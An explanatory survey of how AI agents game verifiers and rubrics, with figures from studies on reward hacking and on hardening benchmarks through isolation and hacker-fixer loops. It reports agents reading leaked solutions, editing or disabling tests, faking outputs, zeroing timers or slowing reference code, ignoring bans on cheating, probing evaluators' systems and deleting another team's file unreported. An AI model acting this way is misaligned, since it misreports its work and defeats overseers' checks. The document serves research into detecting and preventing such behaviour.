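# Hardening verifiers and revising rubrics as AI agents learn to exploit them

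## Verifiers, rubrics and the gap between a score and the work

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. It reads files, runs commands, searches for information and edits what it has written, then produces a result such as a report or a change to a program. Developers who train agents need to judge far more results than people could read, so they use a verifier, which turns each result into a score or a pass or fail. The verifier may be a program that runs tests, a second language model that grades the output against a list of criteria, or both.

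During training, the score determines how the model changes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes the usual loop. The model in training, called the policy because it chooses actions, makes several attempts at the same task, and the verifier scores each one. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and adjusts the model so that above-average attempts become more likely and below-average attempts less likely. Nothing in this loop depends on how an attempt got its score. If two attempts out of eight pass, each pass counts for about +1.7 and each failure for about −0.6. If all eight pass, every attempt is average and the model learns nothing from the task.

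### A test program and a rubric

The verifier for a coding task is usually a set of tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team builds coding tasks from public software projects. The team takes a merged change that fixed a reported bug and separates the fix from the tests that came with it. It then restores the project to its state before the fix and gives the agent a description of the bug. A script runs the tests on the agent's version and returns pass or fail. The team accepts the script only if it returns fail for the broken project and pass for the fixed one.

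Meeting that requirement shows that the tests can distinguish two particular versions of the program, but an agent may produce any number of others. MBPP, a widely used collection of short programming problems, has about 3 tests per problem, and an extended edition has about 105. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied programs that pass the original tests but fail the larger set.

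A written report has no script to run. Suppose a town council asks an agent whether it should replace its diesel buses with electric ones. Someone writes a rubric, a list of criteria with weights, and a judge (a language model) decides for each criterion whether the report meets it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula that turns those verdicts into a score. Criteria with positive weights describe things the report should do, and criteria with negative weights describe things it should avoid:

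score = (weights of the positive criteria met + absolute weights of the negative criteria avoided) ÷ (sum of the absolute weights of all criteria)

The result always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the council's rubric has three criteria: the report estimates the cost of replacement over ten years (weight 5), it addresses how winter affects the buses' range (weight 3), and it contains a figure without a source (weight −2). The absolute values of the weights add up to 10.

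| Report | Cost estimate (5) | Winter range (3) | Unsourced figure (−2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good on cost, silent on winter | met: 5 | missed: 0 | avoided: 2 | 0.7 |
| Empty page | missed: 0 | missed: 0 | avoided: 2 | 0.2 |
| Good on cost, padded on winter | met: 5 | met: 3 | avoided: 2 | 1.0 |
| Clumsy attempt with one unsourced figure | missed: 0 | missed: 0 | present: 0 | 0.0 |

The empty page earns 0.2 because it contains no unsourced figure. Anyone who reads the score as the share of the job done will be misled by that, and the ordering is odd too, since a blank page outranks a clumsy attempt. (In the training data that Mahmoud and colleagues used, every weight was positive, so the problem did not arise there.)

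Suppose an agent pads its report to a council on electric buses with a paragraph saying that cold weather reduces battery range and that the council should bear this in mind. The judge marks the winter criterion as met, and the score rises from 0.7 to 1.0. The council learns nothing about its own routes and has more to read. A report that worked out which routes a bus could still complete in January would also score 1.0, but the two reports differ in usefulness, meaning whether the people they are written for would accept and use them.

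### False positives, false negatives and reward hacking

A verifier produces a false positive when it passes bad work and a false negative when it rejects good work. Gupta and Joshi define the false-positive rate as the probability that wrong work passes, and the false-negative rate as the probability that right work is rejected. Both errors are common. A checker that compares strings of characters may reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2", although the two are equal. In one audit that the survey covers, four configurations of popular mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. As an example of false positives, researchers have induced language-model judges to approve a response consisting of a single colon.

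Language-model judges tend to accept wrong answers, whereas checkers that match answers against a key tend to reject correct ones. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidate judges with a reference panel of three stronger models that took no part in training. On science questions, 19.8 percent of verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model from 2024, were false positives and 4.4 percent were false negatives. For GPT-5, released in 2025, the figures were 4.1 and 2.9 percent. Because the panel is also made up of language models, these figures measure disagreement with better judges, not absolute error.

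Reward hacking is earning a high score by a route that does not accomplish the intended task. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, defines it in nearly the same words. Under this definition, a single attempt can be a hack. Other papers use the term only for what happens to a model over the course of training. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect proxy reward (the score that training raises, a stand-in for what people want) leads to poor performance on the true reward. Under the definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), the optimised policy must also end up with a lower true reward than the policy it started from, even though the proxy tracked the true reward well on the starting policy's behaviour.

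How much intent matters is less settled. The Qwen team treats reward hacking as a special case of the false positive, in which the agent actively exploits something, such as a leaked solution. Ordinary false positives arise from gaps in the tests. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction. In one of its cases, an agent wrote all seven requested tests but put them in a new file, and it passed even though the rubric required an existing file. The benchmark's maintainers called the pass unearned but did not call it hacking, because the evidence pointed to a weak verifier rather than deliberate exploitation. The distinction is sensible when counting how often agents cheat, but it has no effect in training, because both kinds of pass receive the same reward and become more likely by the same amount.

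### Why training finds a verifier's errors

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how reward can rise while the work gets worse. The model assumes that the verifier never rejects correct work. If p is the share of attempts the verifier accepts, and q is the share of accepted attempts that are wrong, then the share of correct attempts is p(1 − q). Training raises p, but the training objective does not include q. Suppose an AI system passes half the time and one pass in ten is a false positive, so 45 percent of its attempts are correct. If more training raises its pass rate, and therefore its average reward, from 0.5 to 0.7, but four passes in ten are now false, only 42 percent of its attempts are correct. In general, the share of correct attempts falls whenever the share that are wrong but accepted rises by more percentage points than the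 acceptance rate.

The process can also reinforce itself, because the model generates its own training examples. As wrong-but-accepted answers take up a larger share of what it produces, they contribute more to the next update. Moya and colleagues call this a local result, because other forces in the same update can oppose the drift or even reverse it. They also prove that the complete record of training looks the same whether every accepted answer was right or some were wrong, so detecting the drift requires information about correctness from outside the verifier.

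*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measured padding like that in the bus report. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. They chose this task because a computer can work out exactly which factors decided each case, so the true quality of every explanation is known. One of their deliberately flawed verifiers rewarded explanations whose cited factors were sufficient to settle the decision. Adding irrelevant factors never makes a sufficient list insufficient, and the model learned to cite more. Late in training, one explanation cited eight factors when three had decided the case. The flawed verifier's reward ended at 0.940, while true faithfulness fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training the same model on the exact reward raised faithfulness to 0.871 on average. The flawed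 verifier also did damage in all ten further runs of the comparison, though the amount varied a good deal and the researchers could not explain why.

The general principle is older than machine learning. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of a 1975 paper on the troubles of British monetary policy after 1971, the economist Goodhart (1984) observed that a pattern found in past statistics tends to break down once the authorities try to use it for control. The popular wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

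Several different things can go wrong under that heading. *Embedded Agency* (2019) sets out a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant with four mechanisms:

- **Regressional.** The measure and the goal correlate imperfectly, so selecting on the measure buys less of the goal than it seems to. A basketball team that drafts players on height alone gets tall players, some of whom are poor.
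- **Causal.** The measure and the goal share a cause, and pushing on the measure leaves the goal where it was. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, but selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better.
- **Extremal.** Optimisation pushes outputs outside the range in which anyone observed the correlation.
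- **Adversarial.** The policy manipulates the measure. The 2022 paper considered the models of its day too weak for this. By November 2026 *Multi-step SWE* was designing its verifiers on the assumption that an agent's code may be hostile.

Testing a verifier before training gives only limited assurance because of the extremal case. Suppose a developer finds that a judge agrees with people on a sample of ordinary reports. Training then moves the model towards reports that nobody had written when the sample was collected, and the judge may not agree with people on those.

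The harm from optimizing a verifier's score depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple model in which the measure equals the goal plus a random discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, Goodhart's law holds only in a very weak form. If the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, very large discrepancies are more common than very large values of the goal. The measure and the goal are then negatively correlated among the top scores, so chasing the highest score does harm. A verifier with a rare loophole that earns full marks is probably closer to this second case.

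In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested which verifier errors harm training by adding errors to a perfect verifier for arithmetic problems. Moderate random errors mostly slowed learning. Errors that depended on the content of the answer did more harm. When the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the right one, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, so almost every answer passed and progress stalled. When it accepted any output containing the word "python", the model wrote Python-like code with an arbitrary number as the result, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the model added a pleasantry before mostly sound reasoning, and its accuracy levelled off too low but did not collapse. The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes well. Accepting near misses on only one side of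 the right answer produced fewer false positives at first than accepting them on both sides, but a worse model at the end.

There is evidence on the other side. Zhang trained small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) for 400 steps on the MBPP problems, rewarding some runs with the original 3 or so tests and others with the extended set. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, and in the main model family nearly half of the false positives they rewarded were programs with real bugs. Yet on fresh problems the two groups ended 0.2 points apart, and the share of false positives did not grow. This is probably because the weak tests let through a different mistake on each problem, and the models were already making those mistakes before training. They had no single trick to learn, whereas with the planted errors "python" worked on every problem. Zhang says the experiment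 leaves open whether larger models would find a trick in the weak tests with longer training.

### Scalable, faithful and robust

The Qwen team says a verifier should be scalable, faithful and robust. A scalable verifier is practical to run as often as training requires. A faithful one reflects what the user wants rather than a narrow substitute. A robust one stays faithful on unusual and adversarial outputs, and under pressure from a model that keeps improving.

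The team argues that most existing verifiers have only two of the three properties of scalability, faithfulness and robustness. Tests are scalable and fairly robust, but they cover only a small part of what the user wants. Language-model judges are scalable and can be faithful, but a model can exploit them as it gets stronger. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust, but there are too few of them.

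The entries are a useful guide more than a measured result, and they are matters of degree. "Fairly robust" is a generous rating for tests, because agents in the team's own experiments tampered with the tests or looked up the solution. The rubric a judge applies limits how faithful the judge can be.

The team goes further and calls reward hacking an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective, citing Skalse and colleagues, but "inevitable" seems too strong. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. They prove that, across all stochastic policies (those that may choose their actions at random), two reward functions have that relation only if one of them is constant, which makes it useless for training. Otherwise, there is some pair of policies for which the proxy goes up and the true reward goes down. The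 theorem does not show that a given training run will move from one to the other, and Zhang's models did not within the steps tested. For a finite set of policies, non-trivial unhackable pairs of reward functions always exist. Still, a developer planning for a much more capable model would be unwise to rely on reward hacking being avoidable.

### Three places where the fault can lie

When a high score comes with poor work, the repair depends on what failed.

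**An agent can get the reward by bypassing the check**, for instance by altering the grader or finding the expected answer in its workspace. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes this from a badly designed reward. The scoring rules may be reasonable while the environment leaves a way around them, in which case the environment needs fixing. The paper acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy, because the rules and the environment define the task together.

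**The judge misapplies the criteria.** The council's rubric might require a cost estimate with its assumptions, and the judge might give credit for a bare number. Mahmoud and colleagues isolate this fault by rescoring the same report with the same rubric and formula but a different judge. If stronger judges don't give the credit, the training judge made the error, and a policy trained against it can learn to get credit this way.

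**The criteria miss what matters.** When this happens, even excellent judges who apply the rubric correctly give high marks to work that readers would not want. Mahmoud and colleagues look for this fault by comparing strong judges who use the rubric with strong judges who assess the whole response without one. Those judges are still models, and their preferences are only a stand-in for the reader's. Gupta and Joshi point out that a better judge does not fix this fault. Test programs also have this fault. For example, a set of three tests applies its criteria without error but has too few of them.

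Which of the last two headings the padded bus report belongs under depends on the wording of the criterion. If the rubric requires only that the report "addresses" winter range, the judge was right to award the 3 points and the criterion needs rewriting. If it requires the report to list the routes the buses could still complete in January, the criterion was fine and the judge gave credit for an answer the report didn't contain.

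## How often agents pass a check without doing the task

All three faults let an agent pass a check without doing the task, and researchers have measured how common this is in two ways. Some tell an agent to get past the verifier by any route and record whether it can, which measures how exploitable the task is. Others set an ordinary task and count how often the agent tries this unprompted, which measures how prone the agent is to cheating. The two methods can give very different results, because a task may have a loophole that most agents never look for, and an agent may try to cheat where cheating cannot work.

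### Tasks that agents can hack when told to

*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) audited five public collections of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer's terminal. A task might involve writing a script, configuring a service or training a model, and each has its own tests. The researchers added an instruction to every task telling the agent to pass the verifier without solving the task as intended. In more than 40,000 trials, they found at least one hack in each of 395 tasks. They then attacked those tasks more thoroughly and confirmed hacks in 331.

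A second paper from largely the same team, *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026), reports that 323 of 1,968 tasks, or 16 percent, were hackable, and describes an automatic method of repair. The attackers were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which were frontier models in the spring of 2026. They could read the task but not the verifier's code. A language-model judge read the 4,848 attempts that passed and classed 3,632, or 75 percent, as hacks. The researchers checked the first 49 hackable tasks by hand and found no mistakes. The 16 percent figure is slightly too low because the total counts 108 tasks twice where the collections overlap. Out of 1,860 distinct tasks, 323 is 17 percent.

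The count rose in October 2026, when *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reported 409 hackable tasks out of 1,860, or 22 percent. The change was much larger for Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used set of 89 tasks, where the number of hackable tasks rose from 13 in the earlier paper to 47.

Neither paper explains the difference. Both describe the same procedure and the same three models, and both report 4,848 passing attempts, 3,632 hacks, and 238 hackable tasks in SETA, the largest of the five collections. The whole increase is in the Terminal Bench family, which went from 85 hackable tasks to 171. Since the number of hacks did not change, new attacks are an unlikely cause, and the team probably changed its rule for counting a task as hackable. That would not fully explain the increase, because the higher total of 409 exceeds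 the 395 candidates from the first round of the original audit. The papers show only that between 15 and 53 percent of Terminal Bench 2.0 tasks were hackable.

A task that survived the audit may still have a loophole that these three models missed. The models also responded differently to the instruction to hack. On the tasks in the final dataset, nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's passes were hacks (1,495, against 38 legitimate solutions), while Claude Opus 4.6 solved tasks legitimately almost as often as it hacked them (1,027 against 1,119).

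### Four classes of exploit

Bercovich and colleagues sort the hacks into eleven overlapping categories, most of which fit into four broader classes.

In the first, the agent finds a leaked answer. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards agency NIST, calls this "solution contamination" and found a mild case in its 2025 logs. OpenAI's o3, assigned to fix a bug in an open-source library, downloaded a newer version and read how the maintainers had fixed it.

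An agent can also alter the tests, or the files they depend on, so that failing work passes. Several 2025 models in CAISI's logs edited test files to skip failing tests or change the expected results. The edits didn't affect their scores, because the benchmark restores the original test files before grading.

Faked evidence is the most common class of hack, in which the agent produces what finished work would leave behind without doing the work. Zeng and colleagues describe an agent that had to write a program to diagnose failing disks. Its program ignored the diagnostic data and judged each disk by its name, so it reported a disk called "healthy_ssd" as healthy. In 2,243 of the 3,632 hacks in *Terminal Wrench*, the agent's solution passed every test but contained no real logic.

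The last class is tampered measurement, in which the agent corrupts the way its score is measured. KernelBench, a benchmark for programs that run on graphics processors, rewards speed. Zhong and colleagues point out that a submission can appear infinitely fast by making the timer always return zero.

### How often agents hack unprompted

Estimates of unprompted hacking vary widely, even for the same benchmark. Cybench consists of puzzles from past hacking competitions, in which the competitor breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden string. Solutions to many of the puzzles are online. When CAISI searched its old Cybench logs in late 2025, it found four attempts that had succeeded by looking up an answer, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) report in *Every Model Cheats* that this is about 0.3 percent of the logs. Their own study, for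 the security company Dreadnode, found cheating in 37.1 percent of passes.

The Dreadnode team gave 23 of the puzzles to 22 models from seven providers. It counted a model as cheating if it searched the web for a puzzle's solution or flag, or probed its working environment for the flag or the grading files. Looking up a general technique did not count. A language-model judge read every transcript, a program searched for signs of cheating the judge had missed, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. When the models had no instruction about cheating, 78 of their 210 passes involved it, and 21 of the 22 models tried it at least once.

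Dreadnode's figure is higher than CAISI's partly because the denominators differ. Dreadnode's 37.1 percent is a share of passes, while CAISI's 0.3 percent is a share of all logs. As a share of all 506 attempts, Dreadnode's 78 cheated passes come to 15 percent. Dreadnode also tested newer models and gave them web search tools without forbidding them to look up solutions. Of the 167 attempts that involved cheating, 161 involved web search. It is debatable whether an agent cheats when it uses a tool it was given and breaks no stated rule, but either way the pass is poor evidence of the hacking skill the benchmark is meant to measure.

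CAISI's definition was broader in one respect because it also covered "grader gaming", its term for satisfying the automatic scorer without solving the task. But its figures for cheating include only successes that a person had confirmed. Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in its Cybench logs tried at least once to guess a flag, and none of the guesses were right.

Dreadnode also tested whether instructions help. The standard instruction was to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to search for the answer. A severe one listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

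| Instruction | Tasks with an attempt to cheat | Cheated passes | Tasks passed without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 78 | 26.1% |
| Standard | 18.6% | 30 | 36.0% |
| Severe | 8.5% | 11 | 34.4% |

Even under the severe instruction, eight models passed at least one task by cheating. Models searched the web for answers on 25 tasks, down from 161, but they probed the environment on 20, up from 15, and seven models that had not probed it before began to. Each model tried each puzzle only once per instruction, so Kouremetis and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from differences of four tasks or fewer for a single model.

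The last column of the table suggests that agents often cheat on tasks they could have done without cheating. With no instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 puzzles, 8 of them cleanly. Under the standard instruction, it passed 20, all cleanly. A score that excludes cheated passes is therefore a fair account of what the agent did, but it can understate the agent's ability.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or forbidden by the rules. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in its cybersecurity tests attempted to cheat some of the time, and that more capable models did not do so consistently more or less often. In one test that was impossible because staff had misconfigured it, the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The Next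 Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives AISI's rates as 11.4 percent of runs for GPT-5.5 and 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. These are lower bounds, because AISI's automated monitor may miss cases. In Dreadnode's baseline, Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat more often than GPT-5.5, on 10 of the 23 puzzles compared with 5.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, studied longer tasks in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which drew on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated in at least 16 percent of the apparently successful runs on the tasks that take people longest. Dreadnode's 37.1 percent is also a share of apparent successes, but its tasks and rules were different.

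A month later, cheating made one of METR's main measurements almost unusable. METR was estimating the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies the task disallows. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

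The most recent rates come from *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they stay out of training data. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1 percent. Grok 4.7 scored 50.9 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 percent. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0 percent, so rates can differ widely between models from the same developer.

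Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, including tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it. Under a narrower definition, this might count as a careless success, because the agent did free up space. The tracker is useful for comparing models under one set of rules, but the difference between its 0.8 percent and the 37.1 percent in Dreadnode's study does not show that cheating has nearly disappeared.

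### Measuring hacking with a planted exploit

Most of these rates depend on a language model that reads transcripts to identify cheating, and it can miss many cases. Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate transcripts for suspicion. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest attempts, it caught 82 percent of hacks when given the agent's reasoning, but only 44 percent when given just the agent's actions and their results.

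Researchers who plant an exploit themselves don't need a judge to detect its use. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) adds a folder to the agent's workspace in the 89 tasks of Terminal Bench 2.1, as if someone had left it there by accident. The folder holds the reference solution, the tests and a note about them. Monitoring software logs every read or write of these files as it happens, and the scoring script collects the log when the agent finishes.

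The researchers ran five agents on every task under five levels of instruction. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent opened the planted solution or tests.

| Model | No instruction | Told to avoid any hack | Warned of an information leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
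| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

Roth and colleagues regard the second column of figures as the most realistic, because a developer can tell an agent not to hack but cannot name a loophole that nobody has found. That general instruction roughly halved the hacking rate for four of the five models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked more often with the instruction than without it. A specific ban can also fail. When told not to read the folder's contents, GLM-5.2 ran the files instead, reasoning that the instruction did not forbid this. Under the general instruction, agents hacked more on harder tasks, and half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of the run.

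The log misses agents that get around the tests by some other route, so Roth and colleagues call their rates a lower bound on hacking. But opening a file is not always an attempt to deceive. The researchers meant the note in the folder to keep agents out, but its text only explains what the files are for. In one run without any instruction, Claude Opus 5 stated in its final report that it had read the full solution and offered to redo the task without it. That run still counts as a hack, although a user who read the report would know what had happened.

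ImpossibleBench also needs no judge, because its tests contradict the task description and any pass must therefore be a hack. Roth and colleagues ran four of their five models on it, leaving out Gemini, and each hacked between 78 and 100 percent of the tasks. On EvilGenie, another benchmark for reward hacking, the same four hacked at most 2 percent. GLM-5.2 had the highest hacking rate of the four when the models could read a planted solution, and the lowest on ImpossibleBench. A model's hacking rate apparently does not carry over from one kind of opportunity to another.

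### Whether learned hacking spreads

A model that learns to hack in training can also begin to misbehave in other ways. The best-known evidence is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. They gave a model knowledge of ways to hack, then trained it on real coding environments where hacking was possible. The model learned to hack, and it also began to feign agreement with its developers' aims, cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage. When the training prompts presented hacking as acceptable, the model still hacked but did not develop the other misbehaviour. Because the researchers supplied the knowledge of hacks, the experiment shows that hacking can lead to other misbehaviour but does not measure how often this happens in ordinary training. According to Zeng and colleagues,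 *School of Reward Hacks*, an earlier 2025 paper by Taylor and colleagues, found that training on examples of reward hacking can be enough to induce other misaligned behaviour. In August 2026, according to InternetUA, another Anthropic study found that models which learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. Zeng and colleagues also cite an Anthropic announcement from that month as evidence that hackable training environments contribute disproportionately to misalignment.

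## Isolating a verifier and repairing it under repeated attack

Many exploits work because the tests run in the same environment where the agent has just been working. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Terminal Bench in which an agent replaced a download program that the test setup later used to install its test runner. Better tests would not have helped, because the installed runner reported success whether or not the agent had solved the task.

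### Grading in a clean environment

The usual remedy is to grade the work somewhere the agent has never touched. When the agent stops, the evaluation software starts a fresh container (an isolated copy of a computer's files and programs), copies in the files on a short list, and runs the tests there. *AutoformBench* (2026), a benchmark of machine-checked mathematical proofs, makes a new workspace from a trusted copy of the task and overwrites only one file and one folder with the agent's work. Everything else, including the theorem statements, the build settings and the list of permitted axioms, comes from the trusted copy, so the agent's other changes are not carried over.

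Writing such lists by hand for hundreds of varied tasks would be slow, so Zeng and colleagues generate them automatically. Their software runs the reference solution in a throwaway container, compares the resulting files with a clean copy, and lists any that changed or that the tests mention. This initial list is deliberately broad and usually covers the agent's whole working folder. A model with access to the reference solution then checks that the task is still solvable.

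The list is part of the defence because it determines what the verifier receives from the agent. If it includes a folder of tests, the verifier also receives the agent's versions of those tests, which may replace the real ones. If it leaves out a file that an honest solution needs, that solution fails.

In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) estimated how much separation achieves alone. They took 419 episodes of reward hacking that human reviewers had identified in public agent runs, covering 178 tasks, and worked out which episodes each protective measure would have made impossible. In four of their seven categories of weakness (seeing hidden information, altering trusted files, passing undeclared material to the verifier and forging the reward), a separate verifier environment would have blocked every recorded attack in 82 to 95 percent of the affected tasks. Hiding the verifier's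 files until grading would have achieved most of the gain against leaked information. These estimates are based on past attacks, and an agent that finds one attack blocked may look for another.

No form of isolation helped when the verifier treated its own failure as a pass, or when its criteria were too weak to capture the task. An exploit can also get past isolation inside a file the agent is allowed to submit. In one theorem-proving task, the agent's proof file contained a setting that switched off the proof checker's central check. The isolated verifier rebuilt the project with this setting and gave full marks. AutoformBench replays every accepted proof through a second, independent checker, which should catch such a submission.

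There is a good case for separating the verifier from the agent before patching it. Houlamy and colleagues report that BenchJack, an earlier auditing tool that also alternates attacks and patches, still found working exploits in Terminal Bench after a round of patching. BenchJack's developers blamed the benchmark's design, in which the agent and verifier shared an environment.

### The hacker-fixer loop

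A clean environment does not fix a check that is too easy to satisfy, such as the disk-diagnosis test that a program could pass by reading file names. In June 2026, Zhong and colleagues described a loop in which language models alternately attack and repair a verifier. Zeng and colleagues added separation and stricter validation in October.

Each round begins with an attack, in which a hacker model receives the task and an instruction to earn the reward without doing the work. It has three tries and can read a summary of what went wrong after each failed one. In the October version, if a try earns the reward, a judge decides whether it was a hack or a legitimate solution.

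A second model, the fixer, then receives a summary of the successful attack, the verifier's code and some examples of legitimate solutions. It may edit the tests, the agent's working environment or the list of files passed to the verifier, but not the task's instructions. If its patch fails validation, the fixer is told why and tries again to block the same exploit. If the patch passes, the hacker attacks the repaired version. The loop ends when all three tries fail or after the maximum number of attack rounds (10 in June, 15 in October).

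One of the October tasks, fixing a bug in the astronomy library Astropy, shows why a single round is rarely enough. At first the verifier received the agent's whole working folder, so the hacker could submit tests that replaced the genuine ones. The fixer limited the transfer to a single file and added new tests. These used a comparison function from another library, which the hacker's code disabled. The fixer wrote a separate comparison function, but the hacker's code overwrote it, so the fixer moved the comparisons into the tests themselves. Later attacks fabricated answers for the test cases, skipped tests or made the run exit early. The fixer then made the verifier check correctness independently and require that every test had run.

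The hacker can read the verifier's code throughout, although agents in training and evaluation normally cannot. Developers have to prepare for models stronger than the ones they have now, and access to the code helps a weaker hacker find some of the flaws that a stronger one could find without it. Once the fixer has closed a flaw, it doesn't matter how the hacker found it. Access to the code made a difference on one task in KernelBench, which scores speed as the reference program's running time divided by the submission's. Hackers that had read the code realised they could slow down the reference instead of speeding up their own program, and one reached a reported speed-up of more than 93,000 times. In 49 attempts on the same task without the code, no hacker found this exploit.

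Withholding the code from the hacker in the loop made the finished defences weaker. In the October experiments, 25.8 percent of Claude Opus 5's later unguided attacks succeeded when the hacker had worked without the code, compared with 12.1 percent when it had read it. In one June experiment on Terminal Bench with the code hidden, published exploits succeeded more often after the repairs than before, in 50.7 percent of attempts rather than 42.9 percent, as confirmed by a judge. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the patches did not fix the original weakness and added new scripts for those exploits to hijack.

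### Keeping legitimate solutions alive

A fixer could stop every attack by rejecting everything, so each patch has to pass three gates in the October version.

First, in patch review, a model compares the verifier before and after the patch and blocks changes that remove or weaken a real check, hide the tests, or demand more numerical precision than the task does. Next, replay runs a collection of known good solutions against the patched verifier, and all of them must pass. Finally, a fresh model attempts the task from the original instructions, without seeing the verifier or the reference solution. This last gate can catch a patch that accepts only familiar solutions. In a task to build an image classifier, the fixer had narrowed the list of files, and all 11 stored solutions still passed. The fresh solution failed because it kept part of its code in a file no longer on the list. The fixer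 put the file back and kept its new checks. A fresh solution that passes joins the collection for later replays.

Together, the three gates clearly help preserve the legitimate solve rate, the share of ordinary attempts that the verifier passes, but their separate contributions are harder to determine. For Claude Opus 5, the rate was 93.1 percent on the original tasks. After the loop, it was 91.2 percent with all three gates and 71.2 percent with none. Removing a single gate had a much smaller effect, with rates of 87.6 percent without replay, 91.5 percent without the fresh attempt and 93.5 percent without patch review. The gates probably overlap, so the remaining two catch most bad patches when one is missing. The rate without patch review may also be misleadingly high, because Zeng and colleagues counted every pass in an ordinary attempt as a solve, and weakened checks would produce more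 passes.

Zhong and colleagues discovered by accident why a fresh attempt is useful. To save effort on KernelBench, they validated patches against the reference solution alone. That solution never uses the standard function for loading custom code, although the task's instructions show solutions that do. The fixers blocked the function along with the exploits, and the loop did not detect the mistake. By the end, the verifier rejected every legitimate solution in the researchers' test set. One further repair after the loop loosened two of the defences, which restored the legitimate solve rate to 98 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 without letting any attack in the test set succeed.

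### Sharing fixes between tasks

Tasks that share evaluation code also share its flaws, so separate fixers would repeat the same repairs. Zhong and colleagues gave the fixers a common code repository and told them to contribute only repairs that would suit any task. On KernelBench, fixers for 45 tasks contributed. For the task the researchers examined most closely, the final verifier contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own.

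Sharing can also spread mistakes. During the KernelBench run, one fixer tested its verifier on a solution that used the blocked loading function, saw the solution fail and narrowed the defence. Over the next two rounds, the broader defence came back from the shared repository and overwrote the correction.

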